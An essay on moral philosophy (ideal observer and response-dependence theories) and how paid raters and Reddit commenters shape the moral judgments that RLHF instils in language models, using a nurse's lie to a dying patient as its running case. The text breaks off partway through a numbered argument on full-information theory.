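# Idealized moral judges and the people whose judgments train language models

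## How a moral standard can depend on someone's responses

Response-dependence in ethics is the view that an act's wrongness consists in its tendency to cause certain responses, usually disapproval, in certain people in certain conditions. Most philosophers who hold the view require the responders (the people whose reactions fix or help to estimate the moral standard) to be informed, impartial, in a normal state or willing to reflect. Each such requirement is an idealization condition, which a responder must meet before the response carries authority. The dispute over these conditions goes back to the eighteenth century. It now bears on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models learn to answer moral questions from two groups that developers did not assemble with such conditions in mind: text authors, whose writing makes up the training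 text, and raters, who score or compare the models' outputs, usually for pay.

Suppose a dying man asks his nurse how his son is. The nurse knows that the son died in a road accident two days earlier, but says he is well and will visit soon. The man dies that night. A colleague on the ward thinks the nurse did the decent thing. The man's daughter, who learns of the lie after the funeral, thinks it was wrong because her father always wanted the truth and he died without mourning his son. The daughter knows what her father wanted, but she is grieving and angry with the hospital. The colleague has seen what such news does to people in their last hours, but she is the nurse's friend and has told similar lies herself. If we are to judge the lie by someone's reaction, we need to decide whose reaction counts.

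People have long disagreed about this case. Augustine, in *Against Lying*, describes a gravely ill man who asks whether his dead son is alive, and admits that human feeling often overcomes him when people put the example to him. He still condemns the lie because, in the translation printed in *Nicene and Post-Nicene Fathers, Vol. III*, permission for one merciful lie would grow by small steps until nobody could find a place to stop it. *An "ethics of strangers"?*, a paper on clinical ethics, reports that older medical texts generally encouraged kind deception and that the modern view is mostly against it, though the philosopher Gerald Dworkin still defends some cases. Nurses interviewed for *White lie during patient care* said they chose white lies over bad news for reasons that included fear of the patient's emotional reaction and not knowing how to break such news, which are partly facts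 about the nurse.

Members of the public also disagree. In *Lay attitudes toward deception in medicine*, 41.5% of respondents thought giving a patient false information was worse than giving true information that misleads, 16% thought the misleading truth was worse, and 42.5% thought the two were morally equivalent. Yet very few of them would support a doctor who lied outright, so even one group's answers shifted between the abstract question and the particular case. A standard based on whoever happened to respond would change with the century and with the wording of the question.

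### The schema and what the theories put into it

Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, gives the general form of theories that tie morality to responses. For wrongness, and in its causal version, it reads:

*x is wrong if and only if subjects S would respond with R to x in conditions C.*

Here x is the nurse's lie and R is disapproval, but S and C still have to be specified. If S is "anyone at all", the daughter's reaction makes the lie wrong and the colleague's makes it not wrong. If S is "most people" and C is "normal conditions", the theory resembles a familiar account of colour, on which a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light. Normal conditions are those in which a response shows the property rather than a disturbance in the responder. Kauppinen objects that this version would make statistically normal people infallible about morals, which they surely are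 not. So the theorist has to add idealization conditions without describing the judges as those who get the right answer, since that would be circular.

Ideal observer theory puts most of the idealization into S. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), Roderick Firth's 1952 version holds that someone who judges the nurse's lie wrong believes that every ideal observer, in ideal conditions, would react to the lie in a way that counts as evidence of wrongness. Firth's observer has several traits no human being has. One is knowledge of every non-moral fact, including how many hours the man had left, what he had told his daughter over the years and what the nurse was afraid of. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that it is unclear how anyone could find out what this observer feels, or why the feeling should bind us.

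The impartial spectator of Adam Smith's *Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) is a more ordinary figure. S is a human being capable of sympathy, and C requires that this person know the relevant facts and have no particular connection with anyone involved. Neither the daughter nor the colleague satisfies C in this case, though either might in a case about strangers. Ben-Moshe builds on Smith to defend what he calls modest ideal observer theory. In this version, people can construct the observer's conditions from their own experience and exchanges with one another, even if nobody in their society has yet met those conditions.

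Sensibility theory, which John McDowell and David Wiggins developed in the 1970s and 1980s, ties a moral standard to the feeling an act *merits*, rather than the feeling it would *cause* in suitable people, as the other theories do. *Moral sentimentalism* (Gert 2015) draws the same line between dispositional and fitting-attitude views. An audience may laugh at a joke that is not funny, and a crowd may condemn a nurse who does not deserve it. Sensibility theorists still need S and C, because we need to know whose sense of merit to trust, but they answer that question from within moral practice, using whichever of our moral beliefs have survived scrutiny so far. A count of disapproving raters is directly relevant to a theory about what causes disapproval, but under sensibility theory it leaves open the main question of whether the act deserved disapproval.

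The difference between drawing a response and meriting it shrinks when the conditions on S are demanding. As Kauppinen notes, one can plausibly say that an act merits a response if it draws that response from people who are well informed, impartial and kind.

### Constitutive and evidential readings

Even if qualified judges disapprove of all wrong acts and no others, we can ask whether their disapproval explains the wrongness or the wrongness explains their disapproval. On the constitutive reading, the judges' disapproval makes the act wrong, as votes make someone mayor. On the evidential reading, the act is wrong for some other reason, and the judges' disapproval is good evidence of the wrong, as an exit poll is good evidence of who won. A lie, for example, might be wrong because it took away a man's last chance to mourn his son. Ben-Moshe defends the constitutive reading but acknowledges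 that his argument does not rule out the evidential one.

The paper *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* points out that philosophers drawn to the constitutive reading rarely let all of people's actual responses set the moral standard. They use the idealization conditions to determine whose responses count. Ben-Moshe says explicitly that if a person, or a whole community, falls short of the conditions, their responses have no authority to set the standard. On the evidential reading, the same shortcomings matter because an ignorant or partial judge is an unreliable guide to the standard.

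A rating project therefore needs good raters whichever reading is true. If the constitutive reading is correct and the raters fall short of the conditions for a qualified judge, their responses are not among those that set the moral standard. Their labels may still help predict how qualified judges would respond, but only so far as the raters' reactions resemble those of such judges. Imperfect raters thus supply evidence of how better-placed judges would react if the constitutive reading is true, and evidence of a moral fact that does not depend on anyone's reaction if the evidential reading is true. The difference matters when raters disagree with a strong moral argument. Someone who accepts the evidential reading can weigh the argument against the ratings directly, while someone who accepts the constitutive reading has to ask whether the argument would persuade a qualified judge.

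A project might also collect ratings for a purpose other than finding out what is right. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either of facts or of what a community believes. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public whose choice settles what the system should do. Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classifies as evidence.

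In a pure extension project, the idealization conditions apply to the designers, because the raters only copy the designers' judgments. Authority in Coyne's sense is practical rather than constitutive, since a vote can bind people who correctly believe its result is mistaken. He also argues that vague instructions mix these roles. A rater told to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own view. He suggests that this may partly explain why raters often disagree, but he does not measure how much.

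### How people's judgments enter a model

A developer begins by training a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Moral reactions enter the training as patterns in that text. If novels, sermons and nursing forums mostly treat lies to the dying as kindness, the model becomes more likely to produce sentences that do the same. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists four stages in the standard procedure that follows, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People write sample answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Raters then compare pairs of outputs. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an output. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings.

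The comparisons are preference labels, each a record of which of two outputs a rater preferred. A prompt might describe the nurse's lie and ask whether it was wrong. Answer A condemns the lie and answer B excuses it. The rater picks one. The reward model has to turn many such choices into scores, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the scores of the two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

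$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side applies the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, to the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 73 of every 100 raters prefer A, and the reward model has only this pair to fit, training produces a difference of about 1.

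That difference would be the same whether every rater leaned slightly towards A, or 73 were certain of A and 27 were certain of B. The formula also doesn't account for who the 27 were. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further limits of the model: it cannot represent ties, it assumes that people who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C, and it reduces every dimension of quality to one number.

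The label also omits the rater's reason. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) collected verdicts and rationales from people and language models on 500 moral cases. The models often matched the human majority's verdicts but differed systematically in their stated reasons, for instance in how much they drew on harm, respect or promise-keeping. A stated reason may come after the verdict and fail to explain it, in people as well as in models, so the study does not show what produced the answers.

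Not every system uses all these steps. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In some newer methods, a language model makes the comparisons itself. In one of these, constitutional AI, the model applies written principles. Human responders are still involved, because people choose the principles and, as Coyne observes, the model interprets them using its training text.

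### Four ways a data population might meet a condition

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments that raters make under instructions, in a cultural context, often under time pressure, and sometimes about ambiguous material. A developer who wants labels that satisfy an idealization condition can intervene on any of these four factors.

One way is to select raters who already meet the condition. For the nurse's case, the developer could turn away raters who have a dispute with a hospital, or recruit people who have worked in a hospice. Coyne argues that raters should be chosen for expertise when they serve as evidence of fact, but that a project meant to learn the community's views needs a representative pool with no special qualification. Selection fails when the test for choosing raters measures something other than the condition. For example, if a developer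 keeps only raters who agree with its own staff, those raters will be informed and impartial only if the staff are.

Task design can achieve some of what selecting raters cannot. The developer can give raters who know nothing about the dying man his case notes, and an hour instead of a minute. The wording of a question also directs the rater to a particular standard, such as company policy, what most people would find offensive, or what she herself knows. Written instructions seem less likely to make the daughter impartial about her own father.

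Statistical correction happens after the raters have labeled the answers. The standard example is length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* reports that longer answers get higher scores and recommends removing the correlation, for instance with a penalty on length during training. This treats length as an incidental factor, one that changes a verdict but has no bearing on the case. The correction works only if the developer has recorded the factor and is right that it is irrelevant. Length is easy to count, but the guide explains the bias by saying that a longer answer is more likely to contain what the rater wanted, so a crude penalty may remove some merit along with the bias. A rater's bad mood usually leaves no trace in the data, so developers usually cannot correct for it this way.

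The developer can also combine many judgments, by majority vote or by fitting one reward model to everyone's choices. Individual slips tend to cancel out if they are independent of one another, but a prejudice that most of the pool shares does not. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooled comparisons yield a single score that depends on whom the developer sampled and on the rule for adding up their choices, rather than a neutral "human preference". If the 100 raters of the nurse's lie had been mostly ward staff instead of mostly bereaved relatives, answer B might have won.

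Selecting raters and designing their tasks can produce raters who meet one of the conditions for an ideal judge. Correcting and combining raters' responses leaves each rater as biased or ignorant as before, and produces a score that no single person gave. This is not a problem on the evidential reading, because an average of several poor thermometers can be more accurate than any one of them. On the constitutive reading, the score does not itself set the moral standard, and its usefulness depends on how well it predicts the response of a judge who meets the conditions.

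## The actual responders: paid raters and authors of text

### Who the raters are

The human preferences used to train early systems at OpenAI and Anthropic came largely from a few dozen people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rate outputs for OpenAI's InstructGPT, using the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people do small online tasks for pay. When they first checked who was doing the work, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. They later sent their priority tasks to a group of about 30.

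OpenAI chose its raters with a test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own. They looked for about 75% agreement but applied the cutoff loosely. Anthropic instead read samples of workers' conversations and kept the people who wrote well and varied their topics, conjecturing that good writers would also be good judges of answers. Its researchers later found that people's performance as reviewers of others' conversations matched poorly with the researchers' own spot-checks of conversation quality. The review scores were noisy, so the mismatch does not refute the conjecture, though it does not support it either.

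Anthropic recruited its MTurk workers from the United States. Of the 28 regular workers who answered its survey, 19 were white, 20 had a degree and none was over 54. At OpenAI, 19 contractors answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters were under 35, 17 had a degree, and 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. If either company had asked its raters about the nurse's lie, most of the answers would have come from fairly young, educated people, and probably fewer of them would have lost a parent than in the general population.

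### Pay and time

Anthropic aimed to pay well above California's minimum wage. Its Upwork contractors could earn an hourly wage, but its MTurk workers earned a fixed sum per task, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge encouraged quicker conversations. MTurk workers were about half of the regular group but usually produced 80 to 85% of its weekly comparisons, so most of the data came from the people with more incentive to hurry.

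At OpenAI, 17 of the 19 respondents thought their pay was fair. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers earned an estimated average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about twice the local average or more. They worked eight hours a day on weekdays and had regular meet-ups to reduce stress. Recent academic studies have paid similar or higher rates. Workers earned $12 an hour in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) and about $15 in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice, paid two raters £9 an hour. These studies recruited mainly through Prolific, a site for research participants, and their rates may differ from those in commercial contracts.

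Researchers often screen such workers by their record on the site. One experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* required MTurk workers to have an approval rating of at least 99% and 100 completed studies. An approval rating, which measures how often earlier clients accepted a person's work, is a reasonable sign of diligence, but it does not measure knowledge of the case or fairness to the people in it.

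The time a rater spends on one judgment is harder to establish. A screenshot of OpenAI's labeling page shows a timer at 5 minutes 39 seconds on the third of eleven pages, though an image prepared for a paper is weak evidence of the normal pace. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Label from Somewhere* that platforms such as MTurk and Prolific reward speed and consensus over reflection. Partly for that reason, the researchers tried asking raters to consider how their own background affected their answers. Instruction also takes time. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, people who were first taught a particular rule for forming preferences took about twice as long as people who were not.

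### What raters see and what the company tells them

Anthropic's raters judged replies to their own messages. A rater typed a message, saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. For the harmlessness data, Anthropic invited raters to provoke the model into bad behaviour and pick the more harmful reply, so that developers could train the model to avoid such replies. These labels record which reply seemed worse to someone who was trying to make the model misbehave.

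OpenAI's raters mostly judged responses to requests that other people had written. They ranked between four and nine outputs for each customer's prompt. Ranking K outputs yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so one rater could supply as many as 36 preference labels from a single prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who sees only the prompt may mistake what the customer wanted. They also stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use it. Raters instead checked for more specific faults, such as violent content or contempt for a protected group.

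Moral questions were probably a small part of this work. OpenAI sorted its prompts into ten categories, including brainstorming, rewriting and summarization, and none was moral advice. Almost half of the prompts were requests to generate text, such as a story.

Anthropic left much to its raters' interpretation, but it told them that "lying isn't helpful" and, in longer instructions, asked them to check specific claims. The researchers still expected little fact-checking from them, and raters often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

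OpenAI's published guidelines, which come from its final evaluations, are more detailed. They define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" and, for most tasks, put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness. A rater may prefer the more helpful output only if it is much more helpful, it is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is outside high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and therapy. In borderline cases she should ask herself which output she would rather receive from a customer assistant.

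Suppose the nurse types her story into a chatbot and asks whether she did wrong. As before, answer A condemns the lie and answer B excuses it. Both answers could be free of factual errors, and the published excerpt has no rule about lies to the dying. A rater who thinks the lie was wrong might still choose B, because A could distress the nurse or because she would want to hear B in the nurse's place. The rater's label would then look like approval of a lie she thinks was wrong.

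### Quality control by agreement

Companies often check raters by comparing their labels. In the usual method, as Bai and colleagues describe it, researchers label a small set of items themselves, mix these into every rater's work, and check whose labels differ from the researchers' or from other raters'. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used test questions on which earlier raters had agreed very strongly. Such questions are good for catching raters who aren't reading, but they reveal little about how a rater judges cases on which attentive people disagree.

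Agreement scores can also penalize raters for taking on hard cases. When Anthropic tried having workers review each other's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A project that dropped raters with low scores could therefore lose the people who had spent the most time on moral dilemmas. Anthropic did not filter its workers this way.

Anthropic's researchers and workers agreed on about 63% of comparisons, while two people choosing at random between two answers would agree on 50%. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the test probably did not produce the agreement. These figures cover all kinds of tasks, and agreement on moral questions could be higher or lower. Arzberger and colleagues report that when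 raters disagree, projects typically take the majority label, average the labels or let an expert decide.

### Is applying a guideline a moral response?

OpenAI's raters put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because the company had changed its instructions. Their moral opinions presumably stayed much the same. If so, the labels are a poor record of what the raters approve or disapprove of. In Coyne's terms, the raters were extending the designers' judgment.

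However, raters can rarely apply such guidelines mechanically. OpenAI asked for outputs that treat others with "kindness, respect and consideration", and no checklist can settle whether a reply to the nurse is kind. The rater has to read the reply, notice her own reaction, and imagine how someone in the nurse's position would react. Following the instruction therefore involves a moral response, or something close to one.

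Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) separate these cases in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They compare raters to judges who apply broad legal principles, and call the freedom those principles leave "discretion". If at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, there is a consensus and the rater has nothing left to decide. If two principles favour different answers, she has to weigh them. If no principle favours either answer, she can choose for any reason or for none. In the nurse's case, a principle of honesty might favour answer A and a principle of compassion answer B, so the rater's choice would depend on how much weight she gives each.

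They applied 21 principles to two public datasets, Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of the pairs. The other pairs had either a consensus or no principle that favoured an answer. Where there was a consensus, the human label contradicted it in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Buyl and colleagues' data can't establish their claim that these labels are arbitrary. They borrowed the 21 principles from another project, so these were not the instructions the raters had followed. They also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to decide which answer each principle favoured. When GPT-4o chose between the answers, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, as we would expect if the consensus partly reflects how GPT-4o reads the principles. A rater who disagreed with the consensus may have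 clicked carelessly or may have had a different, defensible idea of what respect requires, and the label would be the same in both cases.

The distinction is still useful without the word "arbitrary". A label is better evidence of the rater's own moral judgment when her instructions leave the case open than when they settle it. A company that writes more detailed guidelines to reduce disagreement may get more consistent labels, but they will reflect more of the company's moral judgment and less of the raters'.

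Outsiders often cannot tell how far the instructions determined the raters' judgments. According to Buyl and colleagues, neither of the two datasets comes with a complete list of the principles behind it. OpenAI published excerpts from its guidelines for the final evaluations, but those guidelines changed during the project, and the training labels followed a different order of priorities. Anthropic told the raters who were provoking its model that the project was confidential. We cannot learn from papers published in 2022 who rates the outputs of today's commercial models, under what contracts, or with what instructions. Models now supply some of the feedback too. The training pipeline in *Focal Reward* (2026) uses existing datasets and model judges, without recruiting human raters.

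### Strangers who judge a dispute

Text authors mostly write for other readers, and developers give them no guidelines. One large source of moral judgments is "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute they were in and ask whether they were at fault. According to *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), commenters can blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. Readers vote comments up or down, and the highest-scoring comment becomes the official verdict.

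In one post they reproduce, the narrator's 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, asks her to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception. The shop keeps it locked up, so the buyer has to speak to the staff. The narrator refuses because she thinks her sister needs to learn to talk to people. The top commenter blames the narrator and suspects her of a "cruel power play".

The commenters knew about the sister only from the narrator, who had quarrelled with her, and they had no way to check the narrator's assurance that her sister would have managed alone. The forum has no step at which the other party gives her account. If the nurse posted her story, readers would learn about the man's last hours and how hard it was to face his question. They might never learn that he had always wanted the truth, because the nurse may not have known it. If the daughter posted instead, they would probably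 hear that first. Commenters could easily excuse the lie in the nurse's thread and condemn it in the daughter's.

The commenters are also self-selected. Readers with no strong view can move on to the next post, because nobody asks a sample of readers for verdicts. Voting then gives extra weight to comments that other self-selected readers like.

A forum comment is in one respect closer to a moral response than many preference labels are, because the commenter reacts to what a person did, while a rater usually reacts to a chatbot's answer. Commenters also tend to give their reasons, which preference labels omit.

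### How researchers turn these judgments into data

For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built their Moral Dilemma Dataset from 22,451 posts on this forum from the second half of 2024 and 684,360 direct replies. They kept only the verdicts that blamed or cleared the narrator, which by their count made up 98.6% of comments. This excluded commenters who blamed everyone or no one, or who said they did not know enough to judge.

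Developers train language models extensively on Reddit, so a model might recall the forum's verdict on a post instead of working one out. To reduce this risk, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, retell each dilemma without the forum's usual framing. The same model then checked each retelling three times for signs that it came from the forum, and the researchers kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgments, about 32 per dilemma. The preprint of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the forum has over 22 million subscribers, so even a long thread records the views of very few of them.

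The dataset therefore pairs each verdict with a text that the commenters never read. To test whether this mattered, the researchers gave the original posts to one group and the retellings to another, and asked both about the main elements, such as who the narrator was and which action was in dispute. The groups' answers agreed 86 to 92% of the time. This is good evidence that the retellings preserved the main facts, but weaker evidence that they preserved the tone. A boastful or evasive narrator might have lost readers' sympathy in the original and kept it in the retelling.

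The dataset keeps the whole distribution of judgments in each thread, whereas some studies keep only the winning verdict. If 20 of 32 commenters blame the narrator, the dataset records that split, so researchers can distinguish a narrow majority from near-unanimity.

Many other datasets depend on much the same people. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, examines 45 datasets that researchers use to test models on moral questions. It traces the scenarios and their labels (the verdicts on them) separately to four kinds of source: web pages, laypeople, scholars and language models. Most of the datasets combine several of these sources, and most derive from three earlier collections, ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101, which rely mainly on Reddit and paid crowdwork. A model that does well on several of these datasets may be matching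 the same population's opinions each time. If its training text included Reddit, it may also have learned those opinions from the people who supplied the test answers.

According to Clausen and colleagues, Reddit's users are a biased sample, mostly young men in North America. They add that anonymity may make users more candid, because they have less need to look respectable, but may also invite abuse.

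The survey also found that many datasets lack an explanation of what their labels mean. Nine of the 45 name an ethical theory without discussing it, and another eight give no theoretical basis. In three cases, the surveyors could not tell whether the labels were meant to describe what people think or to state what is right. These two aims require different responders, as Coyne argues about raters. Scruples, for example, takes some of its verdicts on who was in the wrong from Reddit commenters. Those verdicts are reasonable evidence of what the commenters thought, but a researcher who marks a model wrong for disagreeing with them is treating the commenters as qualified judges.

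## Firth's ideal observer and the condition of full information

The daughter and the colleague who disagree about the nurse's lie each have reason to discount the other's opinion. The colleague never knew the father, and the daughter is angry with the hospital. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth developed the best-known ideal observer theory by examining such reasons for distrusting moral judges, including ourselves, and describing an observer to whom none of them would apply.

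On Firth's analysis, "the lie was wrong" means that any ideal observer would react to the lie in a certain way under certain conditions. The claim is about what would happen if such an observer existed, so it can be true even though none does. The reaction has to be something like a feeling of disapproval rather than a belief that the lie was wrong, because that belief would make the definition circular.

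### The six characteristics

Firth's observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts, meaning all the facts one can state without calling anything right, wrong, good or bad. So nobody can dismiss his verdict by saying that he doesn't know the case, as the daughter might dismiss the colleague's.

The observer is also omnipercipient, meaning he can imagine all facts at once, each as vividly as if he were perceiving it. Someone can know that a man died without having mourned his son and feel very little, because they don't picture it. We often explain indifference to strangers this way.

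Firth's observer is disinterested if his reactions don't depend on an interest in a particular person or thing that can only be described with a name or a word such as "my". The daughter's wish that her own father had heard the truth is such an interest, but a disinterested observer could still wish that dying people in general should hear the truth. He is dispassionate if he has no emotions that single out particular people in the same way, such as jealousy or personal hatred. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the ideal judge must instead be passionate, because passion motivates action and keeps moral decisions within human reach. She is directly criticizing a related theory by Jonathan Harrison, and her objection has less force against Firth, whose observer can still feel compassion for anyone in a dying man's position.

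The observer is consistent, meaning that he reacts to the same act in the same way whenever he considers it. We would not trust a judge who excused a lie on Monday and condemned it on Tuesday after learning nothing new. He is normal in all other respects. Without this last condition, the definition would fit a being who knew everything and cared about nothing, or one whose feelings did not resemble ours.

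Firth deliberately leaves moral knowledge off the list. If the observer disapproved of the lie because he already knew it was wrong, his disapproval could not be what makes it wrong. For the same reason, Firth cannot require the observer to be kind or just. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, proposes a virtuous observer and accepts that his version needs an independent account of the virtues. Firth tries to do without one, so his theory works only if knowledge, imagination and freedom from bias are enough to turn a normal person into a moral authority.

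The philosopher Richard Brandt, who became one of the theory's main critics, also listed its merits. As Kawall quotes him, the theory explains why we ask knowledgeable, impartial and consistent people for advice, and why we give up our own opinions when we trace them to self-interest or ignorance. It gives feelings a central place in moral thought while allowing moral opinions to be mistaken. It also explains how people can call something wrong without disapproving of it themselves. The colleague might not disapprove of the nurse and still conclude, after hearing what the father wanted, that a better-placed judge would disapprove.

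### Whether ideal observers would agree

Brandt's 1955 objection concerns the word "any" in Firth's analysis. Normal people differ in temperament and upbringing, which affect how they react to an act as well as what they know about it. Suppose two normal people became omniscient, omnipercipient and free of bias, but one had grown up among people who prize candour and the other among people who prize comfort. They might still react differently to the nurse's lie. On Firth's analysis, the lie is wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove of it, and right only if every ideal observer would approve. If these two split, "the lie is wrong" and "the lie is right" are both false. If ideal observers split on most moral questions, most of our moral statements are false.

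Firth replied in the same journal that year, keeping the word "any" and treating agreement among ideal observers as an open question of psychology. Disputes between actual people do not settle it, because the disputants nearly always differ in what they know, what they can imagine or whom they favour. This is a fair answer to someone who cites historical moral disagreements as proof that ideal observers would disagree. But the theory still depends on a psychological claim that nobody can test directly, since nobody can make a person omniscient. At most, we could observe whether disagreement shrinks as people learn more, and it might shrink for a while and then stop.

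Thomas Carson gave up the claim that all ideal observers would agree. In *The Status of Morality* (1984), he relativizes the theory, so that what is correct for a person to judge depends on how she herself would react as an ideal observer. In a passage that Ben-Moshe quotes, Carson adds that ideal observers might have the same attitudes on some moral issues but not on others, in which case the theory would support neither complete objectivism nor complete relativism. For example, they might all condemn slavery but disagree about merciful lies. Charles Taliaferro criticizes Carson's version in *Relativising the ideal observer theory* (1988) and defends an objectivist one.

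Disagreement between actual people is easier for Firth's theory to explain. If "the lie was wrong" meant only "I disapprove of the lie", the daughter and the colleague would each be reporting a feeling, and both reports could be true. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory avoids this result because the two women are making incompatible claims about how any ideal observer would react. This does not show that ideal observers would agree with each other.

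Carson's intermediate view would mean that some disagreements among raters in a rating project are not errors. If 73 of 100 raters preferred the answer that condemns the lie, the other 27 might keep their preference even with better information.

### How anyone could know what the observer feels

Even if all ideal observers agreed, we would need a way to find out what they felt. Linda Zagzebski, in *Divine Motivation Theory* (2004), doubts that we have one. In a passage that Kawall discusses, she says we can guess at an ideal observer's response only so far as we can imagine ourselves in his position. Anyone can become more impartial by trying, but it is much harder to imagine being omniscient and omnipercipient, and harder still to imagine what we would feel if we were. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, explaining why Hume would have rejected such a standard, adds that our estimates of the observer's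 reactions would differ exactly as our estimates of an act's real effects do, so even if everyone sincerely tried to judge as the observer would, they would still have no common standard.

Kawall answers that these critics mistake a theory of what makes acts right for a method of deciding what to do. A father who runs into a burning house to save his child doesn't stop to consult an imaginary observer, but the observer can still approve of him. When we do need to estimate the observer's reaction, we can do so without sharing his point of view, just as we can learn to predict how a bat will behave without being able to echolocate. We can also use whatever methods work for human beings, including talking with people who notice prejudices in us that we can't see.

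The critics also fear that an omniscient observer would respond to facts no human would think of. Kawall's example is a white lie whose rightness depends on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. He grants that this is possible but says nobody has given us a reason to believe it. The best-informed good people we know of do not reason like that. Dorothy Day, who helped found the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for homeless people in New York in 1933, knew a great deal about poverty and, as far as anyone can tell, did not consider remote facts such as the motion of comets. Kawall thinks a virtuous ideal observer would likely approve of the causes she took up, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks more information would change the observer's view.

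Some hidden facts clearly do matter, such as the real motives of a skilled liar or a consequence nobody could have foreseen. Kawall concedes that we may judge such cases wrongly, but he says this is a human limitation rather than a fault in the theory, since utilitarians also have trouble predicting consequences. He then separates right acts from justified ones. An act is justified if it is permissible given what the agent could reasonably have known, and an ideal observer, who knows how little the agent knew, can take that into account. Praise and blame should depend on whether the person was justified. If the nurse had no way of learning that the father always wanted the truth, the observer might disapprove of the lie and still not blame her.

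The reply deals well with the demand for certainty, which few philosophers now make of any kind of knowledge. It is less persuasive about reliability. We can check our predictions about bats by watching bats, but no one has observed an ideal observer's reaction. Kawall argues from the fact that good people with more information tend to react in familiar ways, and he extends this pattern from Day to a being who imagines all the suffering in the world at full strength. The extension seems safe for comets but less safe for suffering, because people's reactions often change when they have to face suffering, and a mind that faced all of it at once might hardly notice one lie on one ward. We also have to judge that Day was a good person before we can use her as evidence. That is awkward on the constitutive reading, where only the observer's reaction can make our judgment correct. On the evidential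 reading, we could at least defend the judgment with independent arguments. Ben-Moshe says he is sceptical of some of Kawall's solutions but gives no argument.

### Whether one mind could hold all the facts

Kawall assumes that a fully informed observer is possible, though hard to consult. Several philosophers have attacked this assumption in criticizing the full-information theory of well-being, according to which what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed.

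Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains how the requirements of such theories grew. Someone who wants a strong drug because she hasn't heard of its long-term effects wants something that is bad for her. So the theory counts only the desires she would have if she knew the facts. She must also be intelligent enough to understand those facts. But she can't learn from a description how a film would affect her, so the theory also requires experience, and eventually requires her to have experienced all the lives open to her.

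Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that nobody could meet that last requirement in a way that would give the theory what it needs. *Against utilitarianism*, a post by the writer Gwern, breaks his argument into parts, which we can put in order as follows:

1. To rank a person's possible lives, the informed judge must know what each life is like for someone who lives it.
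2. Descriptions can't convey all of this, because some experiences teach what a person can learn in no other way.
3. The judge must therefore live the lives, or go through something equivalent.
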